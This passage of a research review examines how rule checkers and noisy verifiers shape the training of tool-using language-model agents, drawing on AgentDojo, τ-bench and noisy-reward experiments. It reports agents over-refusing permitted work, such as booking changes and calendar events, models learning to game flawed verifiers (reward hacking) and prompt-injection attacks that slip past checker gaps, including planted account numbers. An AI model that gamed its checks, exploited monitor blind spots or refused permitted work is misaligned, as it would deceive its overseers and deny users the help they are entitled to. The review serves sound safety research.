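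On a balanced test across agent systems, this guard was up to 16.5 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier one. Fine-tuning on executed traces alone only matched the strongest earlier guard, and reinforcement learning then added 10.4 points. Accuracy counts misses and false alarms together, so the gain doesn't measure the change in the false pass rate. A learned guard also reads attacker-controlled text. Feng and colleagues mark the trace as untrusted input, which reduces that exposure but doesn't remove it.

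All of these figures come from single studies of narrow tasks. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and gave the lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims, each of which rests on one or two studies.

### What 100% conformance measures

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present Agent-C, a system that checks a tool call while the language model is still generating it and has the model generate another if the call would break a rule. On the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose slightly, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

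Under the paper's definition, an agent conforms if its trace satisfies the encoded rules at every step. Agent-C blocks every other trace, so a score of 100% confirms that the software works as designed. The score would be the same if the encoded rules differed from what the policy's author meant.

The paper's refund example shows how a rule can be looser than the policy it encodes. The policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The rule accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but the condition as printed doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer. The refund tool may well reject a stranger's card. If it doesn't, the stranger gets the refund and the run still counts as conforming.

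### Where the errors arise

Monitors evaluate finished formulas reliably. Kekatos and colleagues ran the same STAC rules through three monitors, one of them formally verified and another developed independently, and all three flagged the same 347 attacks. Errors arise earlier, in the wording of the rules, the predicates they rely on and the log.

Translating a written instruction into a rule can make it too strict or too weak. One skill in the tests by Li and colleagues restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model dropped "bulk" when it drafted the rule, so the checker flagged an agent that had moved one appointment. In the travel environment, the policy allowed a calendar event only if the user had asked for its title and participants. The compiled rule checked only that the user had requested some change, so when a user asked for an email, it allowed a calendar event that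 an attacker had planted. Yu and colleagues had a second compilation of the same policy that tied the event to the user's words and would have refused it, so whether the attack worked depended on chance variation between two runs of the compiler.

Sometimes the vocabulary has no predicate for what the sentence means. The first list of conditions that Yu and colleagues used for Slack, the workplace messaging service, had none for web addresses or message text, and 18.1% of attacks got through. The hand-written retail rules they used to measure violations also missed refunds to the wrong card and exchanges of an item for itself. Adding checks for both raised the gated agent's measured violation rate from 3.3% to 6.9%, although its behaviour had not changed.

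Errors can also come from a predicate that exists but is wrong. Kekatos and colleagues recognised approvals by searching for keywords, including "ack", which also occurs in the names of Slack tools. Fixing this and a similar mistake raised detection of successful attacks from 61.6% to 70.1% and slightly reduced false alarms.

Missing events are harder to repair because the rule may already be correct. In one test run by Li and colleagues, the policy required an integrity check between writing an archive and deleting the original file. The agent called a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original. The log contained only a single call to the script, and the checker passed the run. Better rules would not have helped, because the log did not record the write or the deletion as events.

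The log can contain false evidence too. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that accepts a payee if the account number has appeared earlier in the trace. One planted line containing the attacker's account number made the rule miss 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Accepting only numbers that came from the lookup tool for past payees fixed this without reducing detection or increasing false alarms.

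Other rules are stricter than the policy. The airline policy prohibits modifying basic economy flights, but elsewhere it lets these passengers change cabin if they keep their flights. The compiled rule blocked every use of the tool that handles both kinds of change, including at least four permitted upgrades in a sample of refusals. Comparison with the hand-written rules did not reveal the problem, because their writer had attached the same condition to the same tool. The hand-written rules agreed with all 228 refusals that the compiled rules made on the recorded airline runs. Agreement between two rule sets is therefore weak evidence that they are correct when both are based on the same reading of a sentence.

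Fixing a gap in a checker can also make it too strict. On Slack, a rule about unknown recipients was attached to tools without a recipient argument, where it never fired, and attacks through those tools succeeded in 15 of 105 test cases. Changing the rule to check any target of the call stopped all 15. But the agent then completed only 14.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 57.1%, because much Slack work consists of acting on channels and links that the agent has just read about.

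### The return of human labels

Validating a checker usually requires people to judge each run, even though the training loop does not. Li and colleagues read all 152 of their runs against the skill's documentation, and Ma and colleagues relied on people's safe and unsafe labels. AgentDojo is a partial exception because a program determines whether an attack reached its goal. This works because the benchmark's designers planted the attack and know its goal. It is different from checking compliance, however, because an attack can fail after the agent has already broken a rule.

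How the runs are chosen affects the result. Li and colleagues used a language model to find likely candidates in one of their two sources, and they discarded runs where the documentation was ambiguous or the trace lacked the evidence for a judgement. Discarding these runs makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes the cases on which a checker does worst, so the false pass rate of 4.2% applies to fairly clear violations.

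By the same arithmetic that gives 3/n for clean runs, a checker must catch every violation in a sample of about 300 violating runs to show that it misses fewer than 1% of violations. If one run in a hundred breaks a rule, a person reading runs at random would need to read about 30,000 to find that many. Searching for suspicious runs is much quicker, but the violations it finds may be the ones that are easy to notice.

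The labellers also have to agree on what the policy means. Yu and colleagues had a strong language model recheck 160 calls that their hand-written rules had already judged. When the model was given only the clauses that those rules encode, the two agreed on 51.6% of calls, about the rate expected by chance. The researchers compared the 77 disagreements with the logs. The model was wrong in 30 cases and the rules in 3, one case stayed unresolved, and the other 43 depended on how the policy was interpreted. Of those, 24 depended on whether one "yes" from the customer covers several changes or only the next one. Human labellers would face the same question, and the answer changes the airline agent's measured violation rate far more than the checker's known mistakes do.

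Labels also go out of date, because a new tool or model brings violations that the old sample didn't contain. Ma and colleagues propose collecting new labels from ordinary use, where people already approve or reject the borderline calls that an agent submits for confirmation.

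## Mathematical models of learning from a checker that errs

A false alarm trains the agent away from a run that broke no rule, and a false pass trains it to repeat one that did. Whether training still helps on balance depends on both rates, which combine into one number:

J = 1 − a − f

Here a is the false alarm rate and f is the false pass rate. The checker passes a share 1 − a of compliant runs and a share f of violating runs, and J, known in statistics as Youden's index, is the first share minus the second. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin toss.

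On the 152 hand-labelled skill runs described earlier, J was 0.86 for Li and colleagues' rule checker, 0.60 for the language model judge, 0.32 for AgentSpec and −0.03 for Progent. With so few runs, Progent's score is indistinguishable from zero.

### The two-state model

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J implies for GRPO. They reduce training to a single quantity, p, the probability that the model produces a bad run on a given task. In their setting a bad run is a wrong answer, but the algebra is the same for a violation. The checker gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

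1. The average reward is q = (1 − a)(1 − p) + fp, which simplifies to (1 − a) − Jp.
2. GRPO subtracts this average from every reward and divides by the standard deviation, σ = √(q(1 − q)). The subtraction changes both kinds of run equally, so a good run scores J/σ more than a bad one on average.
3. The update lowers the log-odds of a bad run, log(p/(1 − p)), in proportion to that difference and to p(1 − p). The second factor is largest when good and bad runs are equally common, because GRPO learns only from contrasts within a group.
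4. Converting the change in log-odds back into a change in probability multiplies it by p(1 − p) again.

The result is

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where t is training time and η is the step size. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, the share of bad runs falls towards zero. If J is zero, the share has no systematic trend and only drifts with the luck of sampling. If J is negative, bad runs multiply until they take over.

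When J is positive, the checker's errors change how fast the agent learns but not the final result. For example, if the checker has a false alarm rate of 5% and a false pass rate of 10%, J is 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85. According to the equation, the agent then initially improves about 85% as fast as it would with a perfect checker. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

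That estimate is too optimistic late in training. Once nearly every run is good, most of the differences in reward within a group come from false alarms. The share of bad runs then shrinks in proportion to 1/t, whereas without false alarms it shrinks in proportion to 1/t².

### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that errors are random. Every violating run has the same independent chance f of passing, whatever the agent did in it. But a fixed program's errors depend on what the agent did. If a payment goes through a tool that the rule doesn't cover, the checker passes it every time.

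The model also requires both compliant and non-compliant runs to occur from the start. If the agent never produces a compliant run on a task, p stays at 1, as with the original bill task. Steps must be small, and the equation describes average behaviour, which small groups of runs match only roughly. The reward covers a single pass or fail, so the model cannot be used to determine how large a penalty must be to outweigh task success.

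Finally, the equation leaves out the KL penalty, a term that many developers add to keep the model close to its starting version. Rad and colleagues show that, with this penalty, p settles between zero and its starting value instead of falling to zero. The point where it settles depends on J, so random errors do affect the final result.

### Experiments with random errors

The experiments on noisy rewards use mathematics and code, not safety rules. Researchers in those fields can start with a checker they trust, corrupt its verdicts at a known rate during training, and score the trained model with the original checker. In these experiments, a false alarm means rejecting a correct answer, and a false pass means accepting a wrong one.

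Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems and tested it on 594 others. They flipped the checker's verdicts at random and repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

| J | False pass rate | False alarm rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
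| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction clearly changes at zero. Training stopped after 1,410 updates, so it is unclear whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one.

The two settings with a J of 0.3 gave different results because false passes did more damage than false alarms. Rad and colleagues link this to their result for late training, but that result favours a checker without false alarms, which is the one that did worse. The equation does fit the finding at the starting score, where 87% of answers are wrong. There it predicts that learning is more than twice as fast with the false alarms as with the false passes. But for an agent that breaks a rule in only 5% of runs, it predicts that the checker without false alarms trains the agent nearly four times as fast as the other.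 That case is closer to a deployed agent, but these experiments don't test it.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used 374 short Python problems for training and 90 for validation. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they chose at random whether to flip the verdicts on its whole group of runs. A flip exactly reverses the ranking within the group, so with flip probability r, the average update is 1 − 2r times the clean one. This factor equals J.

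Their model, Qwen3 8B, scored 0.487 before training, where the score is the average share of unit tests passed minus a penalty for badly formatted answers. Its best score averaged 0.900 with clean verdicts, 0.896 with 20% flipped, 0.880 with 30%, 0.817 with 40% and 0.599 with 50%. The improvement at 50%, where J is zero, probably reflects the formatting penalty, which the researchers never corrupted. Flipping verdicts for individual runs rather than whole groups did more harm, lowering the best score to 0.864 at a rate of 10%. In a small check on graduate-level science questions, with one training run per condition, the score rose from 0.540 to 0.600 with clean verdicts and to 0.603 with 30% of groups flipped.

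A developer who knows the checker's error rates can correct for them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace each reward r with (r − f)/(1 − a − f), where f is the false pass rate and a is the false alarm rate. They tested this on mathematics with a false pass rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 20%. A pass then counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14, so a correct answer earns 1 on average and a wrong one 0. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. A second version needs only the false alarm rate. Both versions brought scores on six mathematics benchmarks close to those from training on error-free verdicts.

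Cai and colleagues also tried real checkers on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which averaged 20.3% before training. Training with a rule-based answer checker raised this to 31.6%, and training with a language model judge raised it to 27.0%. The second correction reached 33.7%, using a false alarm rate estimated by having a small model recheck some rejected answers.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, includes two findings that the theory doesn't easily explain. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although J was 0.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a standard benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. The cause of this gain is disputed, but one explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Because most of these experiments use Qwen models, improvement under noise is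 weaker evidence for the theory than it appears.

### When the errors follow a pattern

Cai and colleagues ran one more test, in which the false alarm rate depended on how the answer was written. It was 5% for some formats and 45% for others, with a false pass rate of 20% throughout. J was therefore 0.75 or 0.35, and positive in every case. The two-state model predicts slower progress. Instead, uncorrected training lowered the average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, below where the model had started. (Both corrections still worked, at 31.2% and 31.9%.)

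An error is systematic if it depends on what is in the run. To see the effect on rejection sampling, suppose 37 of 100 runs violate a rule and the checker is the same as before, passing 95% of compliant runs and 10% of violating ones. On average, it keeps 59.85 compliant runs and 3.7 violating ones, so about 5.8% of the kept runs violate the rule.

Suppose, as an idealisation, that the next version of the agent produces violating and compliant runs in the same proportions as the kept set. Each round then multiplies the ratio of violating to compliant runs by f/(1 − a), here 0.105. About 0.6% of runs violate after the second round, and about 0.07% after the third. The multiplier is below 1 exactly when J is positive, so filtering has the same three regimes as GRPO.

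Now suppose the checker cannot detect 5 of the 37 violations, such as a file deletion inside a script. It passes the runs with these violations 95% of the time, the same rate as for compliant runs, and still catches 90% of the other 32.

| | Compliant | Visible violations | Hidden violations | Checker's pass rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.0% | 32.0% | 5.0% | 67.8% | 0.74 |
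| After round 1 | 88.3% | 4.7% | 7.0% | 91.0% | 0.34 |
| After round 2 | 92.2% | 0.5% | 7.3% | 94.6% | 0.06 |
| In the limit | 92.6% | 0% | 7.4% | 95.0% | 0 |

Repeated filtering eliminates the visible violations but leaves the ratio of hidden violations to compliant runs at 5 to 63. The hidden violations' share of all runs therefore rises toward 5/68, or about 7.4%, and further rounds do not lower it. Systematic errors thus set a minimum violation rate, while random errors slow learning.

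The last column shows how this fits with the two-state model. The sign of J still gives the direction of change at each moment, but J changes as the agent changes. A labelled test before training would have given a fairly high J of 0.74. As the visible violations disappear, the checker's false pass rate on the remaining ones rises towards 95%, and J falls to zero.

The checker's pass rate does not reveal the hidden violations. It rises from 67.8% to 95.0%, exactly the rate that an agent with no violations would get. A rejection does not indicate a hidden violation either, because the 5% of runs that the checker still rejects contain hidden violations in the same proportion as the runs it passes.

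*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) describes a similar effect in a much simpler setting, where a linear regression is repeatedly fitted to synthetic data that a verifier has filtered. With a biased verifier, the estimate moved to the verifier's centre instead of the true values after 60 rounds.

Real fine-tuning doesn't reproduce the proportions in its training data exactly. Learning to avoid visible violations might also reduce hidden ones that resemble them, or it might lead the agent to substitute hidden violations for visible ones. Selecting runs for task success can also increase the share of hidden violations. Suppose compliant runs complete their task 60% of the time and runs with hidden violations complete it 80% of the time, perhaps because they skip a confirmation. The ratio of hidden violations to compliant runs then grows by a third each round, and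 hidden violations outnumber compliant runs by the ninth round.

### Errors that a model learns to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced such effects deliberately. They used a close relative of GRPO to train two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and gave an otherwise perfect checker one specific flaw at a time.

In one version, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was passing almost every answer, so the runs in a group no longer differed in reward, and accuracy stalled. In another, it accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it but kept most of its arithmetic ability. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a clean checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell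 to 0.6%. The model had learned to write text that looked like Python code and then make up the output.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the runs containing the trigger are at the start and whether those runs are better or worse than average on the true measure. Common triggers that occur with bad answers lead to collapse. Triggers that occur with good answers lead to a plateau, even if they are rare at first, because training reinforces them along with the correct work. Rare triggers that occur with bad answers tend to disappear.

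Neither the initial error rate nor J predicts which of these will happen. When the researchers halved the range of near misses the checker accepted and put all of it on one side of the right answer, the initial false pass rate fell but the final accuracy got worse. The one-sided reward seems to have made the model consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Systematic false alarms were less harmful. A checker that rejected every answer in English started with a false alarm rate near 100%, yet one model switched to Chinese and went on to learn the arithmetic. An agent can adapt this way only if it has another way to do the task. Under the airline rule that blocked permitted cabin changes, the agent has no other way to make the change, so it would probably learn to avoid cabin changes.

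Model judges can produce the same divergence even when no one deliberately introduces a flaw. In one run by Plesner and colleagues, a judge with 4 billion parameters supplied the rewards. Its scores kept rising, but performance on the real tests peaked at 0.704 early in training and ended at 0.652. With a larger judge, performance peaked at 0.871. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers don't claim to know what the smaller judge was rewarding.

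No theory yet predicts these outcomes for GRPO. Gupta and Joshi call this the largest gap in the field, and they found no studies that trained on checks of an agent's multi-step work. The size of the effects for safety rules is therefore unknown, but a fixed rule errs on the same kinds of cases every time, as the checkers in the arithmetic experiments were designed to do.

Occasional access to a correct checker helps. In the arithmetic experiments, using one at every tenth step mostly meant that learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work. For an agent's safety rules, the nearest thing to a correct checker is usually a person reading runs. Detecting a floor takes far fewer labels than training does. If 7.4% of passed runs contain a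 hidden violation, a person who reads 40 of them at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided the log contains enough information to recognise it.

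## Experiments that filter and rank an agent's own runs

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to plan for a self-driving car. They wanted to replace human preference labels, so they trained the model on a formal checker's verdicts. They checked the model's written plans, not a log of what the car had done.

### Driving plans ranked by formal verification

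The method has five steps:

1. The model, Llama2-7B, writes several plans for a task such as "turn right at the traffic light".
2. A second query rephrases each plan in a fixed vocabulary of ten observations, such as "car from left", and four actions.
3. A program turns the plan into a finite automaton and combines it with another, supplied by people, that describes how lights, cars and pedestrians can change.
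4. A model checker tests every sequence that the combination allows against 15 traffic rules in temporal logic.
5. For any two plans for the same task, the one that satisfies more rules becomes the preferred plan. About 3,000 such pairs went into DPO.

Model checking finds faults that a test drive could easily miss. In one plan, the vehicle checked the light, then checked for cars from the left, then for pedestrians, and then turned. If the light went red and a car arrived while the vehicle was checking for pedestrians, the vehicle would turn into that car's path.

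After training, the plans satisfied over 90% of the rules, up from 60%, and they also improved on tasks left out of training. Yang and colleagues then ran the plans in a driving simulator and reported results for five rules, each of which the model followed more often than before training.

The score is a poor measure of driving, though. Under the rules as printed, a car that never moved would satisfy at least 12 of the 15, or 80%. The car does move in the example plans, but the plan for a left turn at a green arrow lost a precaution. Before training, it included waiting for oncoming traffic to clear. Afterwards, it had the car turn as soon as the arrow was green, and it passed all 15 rules.

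### Building training data from gate verdicts

Policy-Verified Self-Training, a single-author preprint by Yu from October 2026, applies the same idea to the execution traces of tool-using agents. Its checker is the gate that Yu and colleagues compile from a one-page policy, with three rules for AgentDojo's banking environment, three for travel and four for workspace (email, calendar and files).

Before each tool call, the gate rebuilds a record of who said what, separating the user's own words, text that tools returned, names in the sender and recipient fields of account records, and any source the user told the agent to consult. Text from a tool never moves into the user's part of the record. Yu scores a stored run by replaying the gate over it.

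Yu uses the reward described earlier, u − λv, only to sort runs. A run is a positive if it succeeds with no refusable call, and a run without violations ranks above one with violations on the same task. Because a single violation disqualifies a run, Yu doesn't have to choose a value for the penalty λ.

The main model is Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It attempted each combination of training task and attack four times, and Yu also collected runs without attacks, for a total of 2,351 scored runs. The first training stage used rejection sampling, fine-tuning the model on 158 positives, with at most eight from any task. The second stage applied DPO to the resulting model, using 113 pairs. In each pair, the preferred run is a positive, and the rejected run is a violating run on the same task, cut off right after the turn with the first refused call. An extra loss term also trains the model to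 imitate the preferred run directly.

Yu tested the model on 23 held-out user tasks, each combined with every attacker goal in its environment. The model had been trained on these attacker goals. The gate was off during testing, so the results measure the model's behavior without that protection.

### Which failures the model should learn from

Yu tested whether the gate's verdicts mattered by training other versions that differed only in where the rejected runs came from. All the DPO versions started from the same filtered model and used the same preferred runs. In the table, a "violating" run is one with at least one call that the gate would have refused.

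| Training | Rejected runs that violate | Violating runs in the test | Successful attacks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Imitating all successes | – | 30.8% | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| Imitating compliant successes | – | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| DPO against violation-free failures | 0% | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| DPO against any failures | 55% | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
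| DPO against successful attacks | 54% | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| DPO against runs the gate chose | 100% | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

Filtering with the gate did little more than filtering on success. DPO against violation-free failures didn't reduce violations further, so preference training alone doesn't explain the result. The result seems to depend on the share of rejected runs that contain a violation. Linear interpolation between the versions with 0% and 100% gives about 20% violating runs at the halfway point, close to what the two mixed versions scored.

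That also explains why attack labels did worse than the gate on this measure. An attack label marks only runs in which the attacker achieved their goal. An agent can attempt a forbidden payment without achieving the attacker's goal, or achieve that goal through a reply or a call that no rule covers.

The violation-free version had 73 pairs, 6 of them from banking, while the gate's version had 113, 30 of them from banking. Training on a random 73 of the gate's pairs left violations in 6.2% of runs, so the number of pairs doesn't explain the difference between the versions. However, the random cut didn't match the violation-free version's mix of environments. Even 28 pairs brought violations down to 17.3%.

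The intervals are wide because there are only 23 test tasks. Resampling whole tasks puts the advantage of gate-chosen negatives at 11 to 45 percentage points over violation-free negatives and 0.4 to 29 points over attack-labelled ones. Yu's ± figures for repeated training, such as 10.3 ± 0.9%, cover only changes in the random starting weights and data order, because the training runs and test tasks stayed the same.

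A more basic problem is that the gate both chose the training data and counted the violations in the test. AgentDojo's program for detecting successful attacks is a separate measure, which Yu used in training only to pick the attack-labelled negatives. By that measure, attacks succeeded in 0.4% to 1.2% of runs for the three DPO versions with violations among their rejected runs, and in 6.5% for the version without them. This supports the claim that the model has to see violations as negatives. It doesn't show that the gate works better than attack labels, since those two versions scored 0.5% and 0.4%, and the gap between them appears only in the gate's own count.

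Neither measure detects the injected payments to known payees that the gate permits, so both columns would stay unchanged if training made these payments more common.

### Where to cut a rejected run

A gate verdict identifies a specific call as well as a run. To test whether the call matters, Yu kept the gate's negatives but cut each one at a random turn. The share of runs with violations rose from 9.2% to 16.9%, with each version trained once. On the test cases that every version completed, the difference was 6.9 points, with an interval that starts at zero. Cutting the attack-labelled negatives right after their first state-changing call, which isn't necessarily the forbidden one, lowered the share only slightly, from 22.0% to 19.8%.

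Stronger evidence for precise comparisons comes from simulated household robots. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also began with an agent's own unsafe runs, flagged by fixed conditions in the simulator. They restored the simulator to the step that caused the problem and had the agent choose again with a hint from GPT-4o. They then removed the hint and paired the two choices. The choices in each pair share the same history up to that step, whereas Yu's pairs come from separate runs that may have diverged earlier.

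On 32 test tasks, the untrained agent completed one safely. DPO on whole runs completed none safely, even when both runs in each pair had finished the task. DPO on the matched choices completed nine, but fine-tuning on good examples alone completed seven. On variants with an extra object in the scene, these two methods scored almost the same (35.5% and 34.7%). Lee and colleagues also used the 32 test tasks to choose which version of each model to keep, which tends to inflate the scores. DPO on the matched choices doesn't need human labels on individual training runs, but it relies on a stronger model to locate the mistake and on a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

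In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office in which each tool is labelled by whether it only reads, makes a correctable change, or does something irreversible. A program can use these labels to check a trace for unconfirmed deletions, repeated actions and changes made without first reading the current state. Imitating correct traces raised Qwen3-4B's task success from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 52% to 81% on a harder set. Adding negative examples, through DPO or either of two methods that lower the probability of a bad action, brought no gain over further imitation on any held-out set.

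The disagreement may come from how the negatives were made. Kovalenko and Redchych altered correct traces and found unnecessary calls in deliberately wasteful ones, so many of their negatives may show mistakes that the trained model rarely made. Yu's negatives came from the model itself, which still broke rules in more than a quarter of its runs after imitation training. No experiment has compared the two kinds of negatives on the same tasks.

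### New attacks, an excluded environment and a second model

Yu's training also helped the agent resist attacks worded differently from those it had seen. With a different template around the planted instruction, training reduced violating runs from 37.7% to 11.0% and successful attacks from 14.3% to 1.2%.

A harder test left the workspace environment out of training. Training only on banking and travel reduced the share of workspace runs with violations from 34.8% to 16.7%, compared with 14.1% for an agent trained on all three environments. Most of the improvement was on two tools that workspace shares with travel. Forbidden emails disappeared, and forbidden calendar events fell from 22.6% of runs to 8.3%. Among workspace-only tools, forbidden email deletions also disappeared, but forbidden file deletions rose from 3.9% to 8.3%. The agent seems to have learned something like "don't act on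 a target the user didn't name" for familiar actions, but not much about unfamiliar ones.

Yu recommends leaving the gate on after training. The gate intervened in 39.2% of attacked runs with the original agent and 8.8% with the trained agent. With the gate on, no attack succeeded against either agent, and the trained agent completed 36.0% of tasks, compared with 32.2% for the original.

On a second model, Qwen3-4B, the full method reduced the share of runs with violations from 37.3% to 10.2% and stopped every attack, but task success fell from 48.6% to 38.0%. Imitation alone raised task success to 52.5% but reduced violations only to 31.4%. Both models are from the same family, and Yu tested nothing larger than 8 billion parameters. A stronger model may start with fewer violations and so produce fewer negative examples to learn from.

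### When success already implies compliance

Yu identifies two conditions for a verdict to give the model useful information. The first is that task success must not already imply compliance. AgentDojo meets this condition because a run can pass the task check even if it also sends money to the thief. Of 570 successful training runs, 71 contained a violation. The other seven-eighths were clean, which is why the gate added so little as a filter.

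On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the success test compares the final booking database with the correct one. A forbidden change usually makes the database wrong, so the run fails anyway. With the gate on, 1 of 152 successful runs contained a violation, compared with 10 of 189 with it off. The share of successful runs with violations also depends on the agent. A larger model working without a gate broke a rule in 17 of its 98 successful airline runs.

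Yu also trained on this benchmark, using 16 hand-written rules as the checker. Yu first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on successful runs from a larger model that followed the rules, then on some from an already fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B, and finally trained it with DPO.

| Airline agent | Task success | Record changes per run | Changes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.7% | 3.20 | 88.5% |
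| Imitating a larger model | 23.3% | 0.73 | 40.9% |
| The same, with retail runs added | 35.0% | 0.75 | 33.3% |
| Imitating the larger model and its own copy | 40.0% | 0.78 | 46.8% |
| Then DPO, negatives chosen by verdict | 31.7% | 0 | None made |
| Then DPO, negatives chosen without it | 30.0% | 0.40 | 41.7% |

When trained with negatives chosen by verdict, the agent changed no bookings in 60 simulated conversations. It still scored higher than the original model, presumably because some customers ask for things the policy forbids, and the correct outcome is then to leave the database unchanged. Judged only by violations and task success relative to the original model, this would look like an improvement, but the count of record changes shows that the agent was avoiding changes.

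Yu's explanation is that the violating runs consist largely of the same kinds of change that the tasks require, so DPO makes those changes less likely in general. Reinforcement learning with a penalty on violations can lead to the same inaction. The table's gains from imitation are also less certain than they look, because the training data for those models included runs on 10 to 12 of the 20 test tasks. Each row in the table comes from one training run.

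### Tools that the agent stopped using

The second condition is that the training data must include both permitted and forbidden uses of a guarded tool. If the data contain only forbidden payments, the rule "never pay" fits them as well as "pay only people the user named".

Banking came close to that case. None of the compliant training runs contained a payment the user wanted. The only successful payments were on the bill-file task from the banking example, where the gate also blocks the legitimate payment. In the 45 banking test runs, the original model made 41 payments that the gate would block and 11 that it would allow. After training, those numbers fell to 0 and 1. It is unclear how much useful work was lost, because some of the 11 were injected payments to known payees, and banking task success stayed at 40.0%.

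Task success in travel fell by half after training, from 33.3% to 16.7%. Two of the travel test tasks require a calendar event. The original model completed 9 of its 14 runs on them, but the trained model completed none and stopped creating events. The training runs included 25 legitimate uses of the calendar tool, so training on both legitimate and illegitimate uses doesn't guarantee that the model learns the difference. Yu also tried limiting the negatives for each tool to twice its legitimate uses. Overall task success rose to 43.9%, but the gain was in workspace, and the trained model still completed neither travel task.

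Average success across all three environments on tasks that require a change barely changed, from 21.5% before training to 21.1% after it, because success rose in workspace but fell sharply in travel.

The agent learned some distinctions. Yu took 41 points from training-task runs where the next call could go to either a permitted or a forbidden target, and had both the original and the trained model continue from each version. The original model made the forbidden call in 23 cases and the permitted one in 8. The trained model made none of the forbidden calls and 10 of the permitted ones. All ten were payments or emails, and it made no hotel reservations or calendar events, even when they were permitted. Thirteen of the 41 points also appeared in its negative training examples, so memorization may explain part of this result.

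Some of the avoidance began with errors in the gate. Of the 71 successful runs it flagged as violating, 26 were false alarms, in which the refused call was the action the user had requested. If the other 45 were real violations, the gate wrongly flagged only about 5% of the compliant successes. But the errors were systematic. All 26 came from four tasks: the bill payment and three workspace tasks in which the user hadn't specified a title, participant or file identifier. The gate labeled no successful run of these tasks as compliant, so they contributed no pairs.

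The errors also affect the test results. In one of the two travel tasks, the user asks the agent to "add an event", but the gate's list of twelve request words doesn't include "add". Adding the event therefore counted as a violation, and agents that ignored the request scored better. Some of the measured fall in violations may have come from agents no longer doing requested work.

A simple check would have found these errors before training. Yu recommends replaying the untrained model's runs through the gate and looking for successful runs in which the gate would block a requested action. This needs no human labels, because the benchmark already specifies which actions a task requires. Yu did not correct the rules before training, so it is still unknown how much avoidance a corrected gate would prevent.

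Poor training data can teach a model to avoid calling tools, even without a gate. Kovalenko and Redchych found that refusals in widely used public datasets had this effect on a small model. Its accuracy on one part of a standard tool-calling benchmark fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, and removing the refusals brought it back to 84.8%. The problem had not shown up in its scores on the researchers' own tasks.

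Large models can also be too reluctant to act. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) gave 17 model and agent set-ups matched tasks that varied how risky an action looked separately from whether it was authorised. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. A test set therefore needs permitted tasks that resemble violations, because an agent that avoids a tool will fail them. The experiment doesn't identify which part of GPT-5.5's training caused these results.

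## Experiments that penalise violations during reinforcement learning

Yu wrote down the reward u − λv but used it only to sort stored runs. Reinforcement learning optimises this kind of reward directly on the agent's new attempts. Because the agent can discover behaviour that no stored run contains, the balance between the penalty and the task reward matters more here than in filtering.

### A signal from runs that all fail

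GRPO provides no training signal when every run in a group earns the same reward. If task success is the only reward, this happens whenever all the runs fail or all succeed, even if half of the successful runs broke a rule.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, describe this in terms of variance, the average squared distance of the rewards from their mean. They write a run's reward as R = O + βΦ, where O is the task outcome, Φ is a score that a program gives to the steps, and β is the weight of that score. Within a group,

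Var(R) = Var(O) + β²·Var(Φ) + 2β·Cov(O, Φ)

The covariance, Cov, measures whether O and Φ rise and fall together. When all runs have the same outcome, Var(O) and Cov(O, Φ) are both zero, which leaves β²·Var(Φ). The agent can then learn only from the step scores, and only if they differ between runs.

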